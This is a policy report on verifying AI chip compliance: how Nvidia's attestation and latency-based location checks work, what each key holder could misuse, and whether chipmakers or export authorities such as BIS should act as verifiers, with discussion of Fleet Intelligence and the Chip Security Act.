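# Who should verify evidence from governed AI chips: chipmakers, governments or international bodies

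## What a chip can prove, and what its verifier does

AI chips are processors built for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A few companies design and make the most advanced ones, and data centres house them by the thousand. Governments have begun to regulate AI partly through these chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which rival states would limit AI training and check each other's data centres.

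All of these rules depend on where particular machines are, who runs them and what they compute. These facts are hard to establish. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) found that the existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report about themselves. An export authority can send an inspector to read serial numbers, but inspections are fallible too. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped illegally to China.

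An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and state, signed with a secret key. The key is a number locked inside the chip, which makes it much harder to copy than a sticker. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but the public key can't be used to produce one. The verifier checks attestations and decides whether they show compliance. The inspected party is the owner, operator or state whose chips are being checked.

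### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can already produce attestations, because cloud customers want proof that the machine they rent is genuine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the chip, reconstructs the attestation procedure.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key, the device identity key, into fuses in each chip's silicon. Only one small security processor on the chip can read the key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Every later check relies on this key and the hardware around it, which together are called the root of trust.

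When the chip powers on, it loads its firmware, the low-level software beneath any operating system or application, in stages. It accepts only firmware with a valid signature from the firmware signing key. To record what was loaded, the hardware also takes a hash of each stage, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes at all. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes this as a measured boot. The H100 then combines its fused secret with some of these hashes to derive the attestation key, which signs its reports, so that key depends on the firmware that booted.

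A valid signature shows only that some key produced it. To connect the key with a real chip, the verifier needs a chain of certificates. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches, by signing a certificate, that a key belongs to a named chip, website or person. The H100's chain has five certificates. The first is for the attestation key and is signed by the device identity key. The second is for the device and is signed by an Nvidia provisioning authority. The other three are for the provisioning authority, the chip model and Nvidia's root. The root certificate is signed with its own key, and the verifier has to take it as given. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, since a tampered driver might supply a false one. It then works up the chain, checking with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked each certificate.

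The verifier fetches the report only after that. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a firmware or configuration component, and identifies the driver and firmware versions in use. Another Nvidia server supplies a signed list of approved values for those versions, and the verifier compares the records with the list. A mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

If everything matches, the user can switch the chip into a mode that accepts confidential work. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100, the chip releases the keys for its encrypted session only once the chain checks out, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The encryption there also covers the links between several chips in one system, a feature that Ansari still listed as missing in April 2026. Some such consequence is essential. As the Trusted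 Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) puts it, a verifier that merely logs results where nobody looks has no effect on security. (The group is an industry body that writes hardware-security specifications.)

At this point the verifier knows that a genuine chip booted particular firmware in a particular configuration. That is less than most regulators want. A hash identifies software but does not show whether it obeys any rule, so someone must have read the code and confirmed that it matches the hash. A clean report also does not cover everything the machine does. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run a second, unmonitored workload beside the attested one, and roughly estimates its scale. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1 per cent of capacity would deliver 10^17 operations a second. In about 100 days it would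 reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations would narrow this gap, but Ansari rates them as still needing research and development.

Nvidia's attestation also does not establish the machine's physical location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. It covers the device's identity and firmware.

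### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to locate a chip because attackers can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals often fail to penetrate the walls of data centres, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures delay. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. The signature ties the reply to that chip. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

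IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the formula:

D = T × 200

Here D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent, T is at most 5, because the signal travels both ways. The chip is therefore within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. A radio or satellite link might be faster than fibre, so a stricter verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km a millisecond, which no connection can exceed. The bound then grows to 5 × 300 = 1,500 km.

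This is an upper limit, and a slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is. The chip may be far away, or it may be nearby on a congested or indirect connection. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover a straight-line distance of about 7,500 km. With the vacuum figure, chips that are close enough would often fail the test, perhaps more than half the time.

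The method is therefore better at ruling places out than at finding a chip. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul. A chip there would need at least 4 milliseconds to answer a landmark server in Seoul by any route, so a faster reply rules out Qingdao. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

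Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with a chipmaker's profits. The check works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Determined adversaries can also evade such checks, and attackers have extracted secret keys from commercial chips.

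### Who does what

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, supply the usual vocabulary for these steps. Their document, known as RFC 9334, is an informational publication of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops the internet's technical standards; it is not itself a standard. It distinguishes these roles:

- The **attester** is the device that produces claims about itself, in this case the chip.
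- The **endorser**, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign properly. Nvidia's certificates do this for the H100.
- The **reference-value provider** publishes the approved values.
- The **verifier** compares the claims with those values under a written policy and signs a result.
- The **relying party** uses the result to decide something, such as whether to release data or open an investigation.

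There is also a verifier owner, who sets the policy that the verifier applies. This may be the most important role in regulation, because whoever writes the policy decides what counts as compliance.

An organisation can hold several roles or share one with others. In the location scheme that Avellar and Grunewald outline, chipmakers write the firmware and run the landmark servers, and exporters or end users start the checks at the request of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The agency would be the relying party without having measured anything itself. Nvidia is the endorser and reference-value provider for its own chips, and its *Architecture Overview* shows that it also offers a verification service. Intel sells a verifier that can check Nvidia chips locally, but it still depends on Nvidia for the approved values and the revocation status.

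A verifier can reduce its reliance on an endorser by storing the public keys of individual chips it has chosen to trust. Birkholz and colleagues add that it must still either ask the endorser once, at the start, or analyze the device's security itself. A government might manage that for a few sensitive machines, but it looks impractical for hundreds of thousands of exported chips.

The route the evidence takes affects how secret it stays. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the chip's operator sends evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the operator gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier, so more people may see it. The evidence is sensitive because an attacker who learns that a machine runs a weak firmware version can target that weakness. An inspected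 party may reasonably demand that the verifier attest to its own state before it receives any evidence.

### What each key holder could do

Every step relies on a key, which its holder might misuse or somebody might steal. Operating licences would add another key. Such a licence is a signed permission, usually with an expiry date, without which a chip would refuse to run or would run slowly. Operating licences for AI chips are so far only a proposal.

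| Key | Forge | Conceal | Spy | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Sign any report in that chip's name, without having the chip | Hide altered firmware on that chip | Pose as the chip and receive data meant for it | No |
| Certificate authority | Certify keys for chips that do not exist | Leave a stolen key unrevoked | Help a false machine to pass as genuine | Revoke a genuine chip's certificate, so that verifiers reject it |
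| Firmware signing | Approve firmware that misreports the chip's activity | Approve firmware that leaves activity out | Approve firmware that copies data out | Approve firmware that slows or stops the chip |
| Operating licence | License users who should have no licence | Let a known violator's chips run on | See which chips seek renewal, and when | Withhold renewal |
| Landmark server | Sign false reply times | Hide a chip's move | Learn a rough location, but nothing about the work | Only if the chip must pass a location check to run |
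| Verifier's result signing | Pass or fail a chip against the evidence | Suppress a failed check | Read all evidence submitted | Only if a failed result stops the chip automatically |

A leaked chip key undermines trust in that chip alone, but anyone holding the certificate authority's key can vouch for any number of false identities, which endangers trust in every chip. Gloria Z therefore treats the chipmaker's custody of these keys as an assumption as important as any other in the system. Security also depends on how the identity key gets into the chip. Birkholz and colleagues note that a factory that generates keys outside the chip and copies them in has to keep both the generator and the path secret. The problem is smaller if the chip generates its own key and never releases it, though someone must still make sure that the right public key receives the certificate.

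The firmware signing key has the widest reach in the table, since its holder could do all four things. That reach has two limits. First, new firmware has to get onto the chip, and on Nvidia's chips much of it comes bundled with driver releases, which an owner can decline to install. Second, validly signed firmware that isn't on the approved list will show up as a mismatch, provided that the boot code beneath it is sound and someone other than the signer keeps the list.

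Operating licences would also weaken the owner's ability to refuse updates. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes mandatory updates as an advantage of licensing because they would bring security fixes to users' chips. The same updates could also deliver hostile firmware.

Designers can limit these powers with tools such as threshold signatures and transparency logs. A threshold signature is valid only if a set number of separate key holders take part. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that lets outsiders notice wrongly issued certificates or verdicts.

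### Reading evidence and switching chips off

Some verifiers can only read data from chips. Nvidia's software for managing fleets of chips, for instance, collects data from them but, according to Nvidia, cannot change how they are configured or operate. A check that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies is similarly limited. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a US bill on such checks, stresses that the software could not see what a chip is computing.

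Other proposals would let the verifier, or someone acting on its verdict, stop or slow the chip. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location the regulator cannot confirm. CNAS describes offline licensing, under which a chip would use up its licence as it works and then slow down or turn off. One version that Ansari reports would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal.

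The case for such a switch is that it works where courts and inspectors do not. A smuggled chip would stop being useful even if nobody found it, and the exporting state would need no help from the country where the chip ended up. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest, argues that kill switches create single points of failure. The argument is sound, since a thief who obtained the licensing key could halt every chip that depends on it. Ansari considers the main objection political, because many states will not accept that another power can turn off their computers.

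Ordinary errors are also a problem, though the debate gives them less attention than sabotage. The Trusted Computing Group observes that large AI computers have almost no slack and that one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. If a read-only verifier makes a mistake, the owner can respond during the investigation that follows, but if the verdict operates a switch, the work stops before the owner can contest it. An outage at the licensing server could also stop the work, even without a verdict, once the current licences ran out.

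A verdict needs consequences, but they need not involve disabling chips remotely. An authority that only reads evidence can still send inspectors, impose a fine or refuse the next shipment. The power to check is separable from the power to disable, and an organisation fit for one may be unfit for the other.

### Three settings and four criteria

How much a verifier must withstand depends on who is being checked. Under export control, a state lets chips leave its territory on conditions and wants to know whether buyers keep to them. The chips are in another jurisdiction, and the state mainly needs to know where they are and who uses them. Under domestic regulation, a state checks chips on its own territory, where it has courts and can give its inspectors a right of entry, and it is likely to care more about what the chips compute. In agreements between rival states, each side inspects the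 other. Each has an intelligence service and physical access to its own chips, and may have influence over a chipmaker.

IAPS grades the likely opponents in a similar way. A company under domestic regulation will probably spend little on cheating and be very afraid of getting caught, so basic security may be enough. Large international firms under export control may spend more but still want to avoid getting caught. In treaty verification and the hardest export cases, the opponent spends heavily and does not mind getting caught, so IAPS asks for provably secure hardware or software.

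Ansari found that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature, and argues for a lower standard, under which tampering leaves traces even if the hardware cannot prevent it. One proposed mechanism is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant enclosure with an open-source processor that would verify or limit what an AI chip does. A strong version could run location checks itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests it could instead make those checks unnecessary, because the rules would be enforced wherever the chip went.

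Four criteria apply to any candidate for the verifier's job.

*Trust* concerns whether the people who act on a verdict have reason to believe it. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. A verifier can be trustworthy and still not be trusted, which is likely between rivals.

*Technical capacity* covers guarding keys, running servers and keeping the approved values current. Those values need continuous updating, because the verifier may have to reject a firmware version it previously accepted if someone finds a flaw in it.

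*Legitimacy* is the recognised right to set the policy and to act on the result. A chipmaker may be able to tell that a customer has moved a chip but have no mandate to punish anyone for it.

*Acceptability* is the inspected party's willingness to submit to the check. It depends largely on what the verifier could see and whether it could stop the machines (the last two columns of the table). Without some cooperation there may be nothing to verify, because a chip that its owner keeps off outside networks can't respond to landmark servers or send reports.

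## Chipmakers as verifiers and key holders

Chipmakers would have less to build than other verifiers if governments asked them to verify how customers use AI chips. Nvidia already issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the approved values. Since July 2023 it has run a service that checks H100 attestations for customers, according to its release notes. Any other verifier would have to hire engineers and set up servers, and would still need Nvidia's help.

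A chipmaker can also act quickly because it works through contracts and can stop selling to a foreign buyer without a court order. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under US investigation over the possible diversion of chips to China, and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). The US government added the company to its trade restrictions list seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

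Chipmakers are also well placed to maintain the system. If researchers find a flaw in the way chips sign their reports, Nvidia can write and sign a fix, send it out with its next driver release and update the approved values to match. Nobody without the firmware signing key could do all of that. The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

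Customers may also prefer to have a company, rather than a foreign government, verify their chips. They already send suppliers diagnostic data in return for fewer breakdowns, and a supplier that leaked their secrets would lose sales. The evidence for this preference is thin, though. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool if that helped it get approval for chips. His reason was access to the chips, which a government could also offer.

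### What Nvidia operates today

The older of Nvidia's two relevant services, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, checks evidence from a customer's GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). It returns a signed token that the customer's other software can rely on, as Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service explains. Nvidia's documentation labels this route "Most Secure". That may be right for a customer worried about tampering on its own machines, but the route doesn't help a regulator who doubts Nvidia.

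The newer service, Fleet Intelligence, monitors whole fleets of chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional product for keeping data centres running smoothly, and offers it free. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server to stream data to Nvidia's cloud. In the integrity check Nvidia describes, the agent collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to the attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The customer sees the result on a dashboard and can download it in a report. The check runs daily or on demand.

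The agent collects much more than these measurements. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each GPU's serial number, the server's public and private internet addresses, its hostname, the hardware addresses of its network ports, its software versions and when it last started. The recurring data include temperatures, clock speeds, memory errors and the amount of memory in use. Nvidia says the agent collects only telemetry and data about the machine's state. These records would still show who has which chips and when they are busy, and suggest where they are.

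The customer and Nvidia both see this information. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its customers to improve its failure predictions. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, so the bureau seems to get the information through the customer.

Nvidia stresses that the agent is read-only. If the service showed that some of Nvidia's chips were in China, the company could not switch them off, as Tom's Hardware points out, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

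Smugglers are unlikely to volunteer for such monitoring, so on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Some of those customers may already have been under pressure to join. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers had to enter Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

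When reporting is mandatory, missing reports are informative. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and only 8,000 report, Nvidia can ask about the other 2,000. Nvidia can compare the reports with its sales records, which few other verifiers would have, although those records have gaps because some chips are sold through server makers and resellers. However, the announcement covers only neoclouds, so it would not cover a shell company that buys chips for "its own use".

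The data are also uneven in quality, because Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. It gets telemetry from the H100's generation without a signed proof of identity. An operator controls the server the agent runs on, and could alter the agent to send false serial numbers or route its traffic through another country. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system also uses communication delays to judge location. Delays are harder to fake than an internet address, provided the chip itself signs the reply.

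### Is tracking feasible?

In August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said publicly that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company regards such controls as permanent flaws that attackers could exploit, and prefers software features that the user controls. When Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence that December, it also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology.

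The argument is strong against remote disabling but much weaker against location checks. Transformer observes that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It suggests that Nvidia treats the two as one problem because both could make foreign customers trust it less and so reduce its market share. A verifier cannot ignore this commercial worry, because if buyers switched to Chinese chips, the United States would lose the ability to check those buyers' chips at all.

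The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also objected on technical grounds. In July 2025, it and other industry bodies asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. They wanted a review of technical feasibility and standards first. In March 2026, the association opposed the bill, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

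Bill Foster, an Illinois Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review, for an article published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures. In technical discussions, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster added that the representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

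Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is one side of a private conversation. Other evidence supports his account, however. The CAIS Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security. Eighteen days after the magazine's article, Nvidia announced that it would require its own location tool for some customers. Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

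The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "feasible" can mean different things. Nvidia can almost certainly make an honest customer's chips report their rough location. It is less certain that Nvidia can do this around the world, against owners who try to deceive it and without many false alarms, and it is fair to call that "untested". But the industry bodies also want validation at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund objects that this is circular, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

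### Reporting on one's own customers

A chipmaker acting as verifier would have a conflict of interest, because it earns its revenue from the companies it would report. Billions of dollars of business can depend on one suspicious customer. According to Radar Digital, internal documents examined by Reuters show that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025. The documents do not prove that the equipment reached China.

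In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 two House committees interviewed him behind closed doors for eleven hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The Republican majority's summary, as Gioino reports it, lists things Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped the sales.

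Huang said in a prepared statement that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. None of this shows that Nvidia hid violations. But a test based on what the seller believed is easier to pass when the seller knows less about its buyers. That gives the seller little reason to investigate, so a verifier needs a duty to do so.

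Chipmakers also have some incentives to enforce the rules. They risk prosecution, and a government that distrusts them can refuse their export licences. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia blocked Megaspeed the next month. The timing suggests that outside pressure can make a chipmaker act faster, though it does not prove that the request caused the block.

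Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer, who will report to the board as well as to the chief executive, Jensen Huang. The officer could go to the board if the chief executive wanted to keep a customer, though the officer and chief executive would still answer to the same shareholders. Volkswagen and Boeing are the usual examples of the risk in letting firms check themselves. A chipmaker would have a less direct conflict of interest because it would be checking its customers, but any violation it found would raise questions about its own past sales.

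The conflict also affects a chipmaker's legitimacy as a verifier. A chipmaker can refuse to supply a company for almost any commercial reason. If it refused in its role as verifier, a customer wrongly accused of smuggling could appeal only to its contract. The problem might be worse under domestic regulation, because Nvidia would be inspecting the largest AI companies, which are among its most important customers, and some of which design rival chips. Nvidia could be lenient with a big buyer or harsh with a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from an honest verdict.

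### One service under one government

Several verifiers that look independent rely on the same Nvidia service. Intel's Trust Authority, which can check a server's processor and GPU together, has an option where Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Trustee, an open-source verifier that organisations can run themselves, also sends GPU evidence to Nvidia's service when it is set up according to Nvidia's instructions. An outage of that service would stop all of these checks at once, and an attacker who took control of it could make them all return the same false verdict.

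The service is therefore a single point of failure, a weakness Nvidia also sees in kill switches, although the chips would keep running if the service failed. A state planning to cheat would have one obvious target. Local verification reduces this risk but still depends on Nvidia's data.

Nvidia's terms may also limit outside scrutiny. Customers of the research version of its attestation services cannot use the output to develop competing products, or help others do so, without Nvidia's written approval. Such clauses are common among software companies, but this one is poorly suited to a public verification system, in which regulators would want other organisations to build rival checkers and look for disagreements.

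Nvidia is also subject to American law. The Commerce Department asked it for the Megaspeed records, and can require a company by letter to get a licence before shipping to a named customer. Nvidia's data-processing terms for cloud customers include a clause on requests from government bodies and law enforcement. A foreign customer that prefers Nvidia to the US government as a verifier may get less protection than it expects, because information Nvidia receives can also reach the government.

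It is less clear whether a government could force a chipmaker to sign hostile firmware. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled the question. Even without a ruling, China would have to assume that the United States could use Nvidia's keys, and the United States would assume the same about China and Huawei. In an agreement between the two, neither side could accept the other's chipmaker as the sole verifier.

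### What stays with the chipmaker when others verify

If the chipmaker is a poor verifier, someone else could run the checks. Intel has already made this change for its processors, which shows how much a chipmaker can hand over.

Since 2015 many Intel processors have had a feature called Software Guard Extensions, which runs a program in a protected region of memory and lets the processor attest to it. At first, anyone who received such an attestation had to send it to Intel's attestation service, which returned a signed verdict. In 2018 Intel introduced an alternative, Data Center Attestation Primitives, that lets others run the check on their own servers. Among other reasons, Intel said that some customers could not reach an internet service while their programs were running, and that others did not want to leave decisions about trust to an outsider. Intel closed the original service in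 April 2025.

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and Nvidia, say that cloud providers can now offer checks of Intel processors, software vendors can sell them, and customers can build their own. For Nvidia's GPUs, they mention only Nvidia's service. The table shows which of Intel's keys moved to a new holder.

| Key | Original service | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Intel | Intel |
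| Secret fused into each processor | Intel creates it and keeps a copy | No change |
| Attestation key | The processor obtains it through an Intel service | The processor generates it, using software that a third party may write; an Intel certificate vouches for it |
| Firmware signing | Intel | Intel |
| Signing of approved versions and revocation lists | Intel | Intel; others can store copies |
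| Signing of the verdict | Intel | Whoever runs the check |

The change gave independent verifiers several advantages. Intel no longer sees each attestation, so it doesn't learn who is checking whom. A verifier with stored copies of the lists can keep working through an outage at Intel until the copies expire. It can also set a stricter policy than Intel's and reject a processor that Intel still accepts.

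The verifier cannot be independent of Intel. It has no basis for accepting a processor that Intel has not certified, and if Intel certified a fake one, the signatures would look valid. Intel also decides which firmware its processors will run.

If a government or an international agency took over the checking from Nvidia, it could deal with biased verdicts, secrecy and outages. Forged certificates and hostile firmware would remain possible, because Nvidia would still hold the keys they depend on. A treaty would need further safeguards against these, such as a threshold signature that requires both the chipmaker and another party to approve each new firmware version.

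### Open-source roots of trust

Chipmakers have usually kept their root-of-trust designs secret, so a verifier must rely on their claim that the hardware protects its keys and measures firmware correctly. An open-source root of trust reduces this reliance by letting anyone read the circuit design and the code.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced the Caliptra design in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Chipmakers can build Caliptra into a larger chip as its root of trust. Google and its partners launched OpenTitan in 2019, at first as a design for a separate security chip. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages OpenTitan.

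Caliptra and OpenTitan also take some power away from the manufacturer. Caliptra can require both the manufacturer and the chip's owner to sign its firmware, so the manufacturer can't replace that firmware alone. The owner can also add a random number after delivery, and the chip derives a second identity from it. Someone who had stolen only the factory secret could not reproduce that identity. OpenTitan lets a new owner install their own keys for signing firmware.

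These features mainly protect the chip's owner, who is usually the party being inspected. That should make checks more acceptable to a buyer who fears sabotage by the chipmaker or its government. But an owner with signing power might approve firmware that conceals activity from the verifier. The verifier would therefore have to insist on measurements of whatever the owner loads and also read that code.

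Open designs leave two large gaps. First, the root of trust is a small part of an AI chip, and the firmware that runs the rest can remain closed. Caliptra could correctly report the hash of a program that miscounts the chip's operations. Second, the manufacturer still controls production and issues the first certificate. A published design does not prove that the chip in a rack matches it. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the design under a microscope. This destroys the samples and gets harder as circuits shrink, so it is more realistic for a simple security chip than for an entire GPU.

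## Exporting governments as verifiers

A chipmaker can refuse to supply a customer it suspects, but it can't fine or prosecute one. The exporting government can do both, and it also decides who may buy the chips. In the United States this power belongs mainly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The bureau also holds foreign firms liable under US rules if they resell a controlled chip, a position that Avellar and Grunewald sum up with the government's own phrase, "the law follows the goods." BIS can impose civil penalties on such a firm by itself, but criminal cases need the Justice Department to indict people and extradite them. An American seller is liable for what happens after a resale only if it knew that the reseller planned to divert the chips. BIS's guidance is meant to stop companies from staying ignorant to escape liability. A seller that sees a warning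 sign, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers.

The Commerce Department can also write new rules without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 it restricted AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The aim was to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

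The government also has more kinds of evidence than any one company. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that BIS's sources include trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and overseas checks. Investigators can also act covertly. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Such evidence makes a chip's own signals more useful. For example, if a chip in Malaysia stops responding, an agency with a tip about its owner may suspect a crime, whereas Nvidia may suspect a fault.

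Supporters of government verification can also argue that BIS loses no sale when it exposes a large buyer as a smuggler. This argument weakened in August 2025, when the US government arranged to take a share of the revenue from some chip sales.

### What BIS can check now

BIS's checks begin with the licence application, which gives the quantity of chips and the end user. BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as further checks by the exporter. The exporter must file details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. Officials can compare those filings with invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts to see whether the goods moved as declared. BIS has the authority to make these comparisons, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically the agency does so.

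An end-use check is a visit to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald set out, the company first sends its licence, its inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to BIS.

An exporting government's inspectors may not know how many chips to expect in a building. Licences and export filings record what companies have shipped over the years, not what a building holds today, and BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Suppose the records show 4,000 chips going to a company and the inspectors count 2,500. The other 1,500 may be in China, but they may also be broken or in another building that the licence allows.

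BIS has closed this gap for one group of customers. Data Center Validated End Users, data centres that BIS approves in advance, must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require others to keep inventory records too.

Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, so the present tools catch some smugglers. But Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because, as Feldgoise points out, nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

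### The Chip Security Act, clause by clause

Congress has spent more than a year on the Chip Security Act, which would give BIS better information. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised text in March 2026. On 28 June, Michigan congressman Huizenga proposed a further revision for the annual defence bill in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

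The June amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The definition is broad, and any of these could qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, provided an American company keeps secure control of the chips;
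- location checks that use a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show, with "significant confidence", that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The amendment therefore does not require chips to produce or sign any proof themselves. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might comply by confirming that its own chips were still there, which the amendment calls an attestation.

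The amendment also doesn't name an organisation to run the checks. Supporters describe a company-led system. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that exporters could choose the most suitable method and Commerce could require a second. The June wording gives Commerce more control than that, since the Secretary may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

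Commerce could also become a verifier. The Secretary may check a chip's ownership and location in any manner he considers appropriate, and may keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips could have to supply the information. The CAIS Action Fund has reassured critics that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But if Commerce kept the record, it would hold much of that data too.

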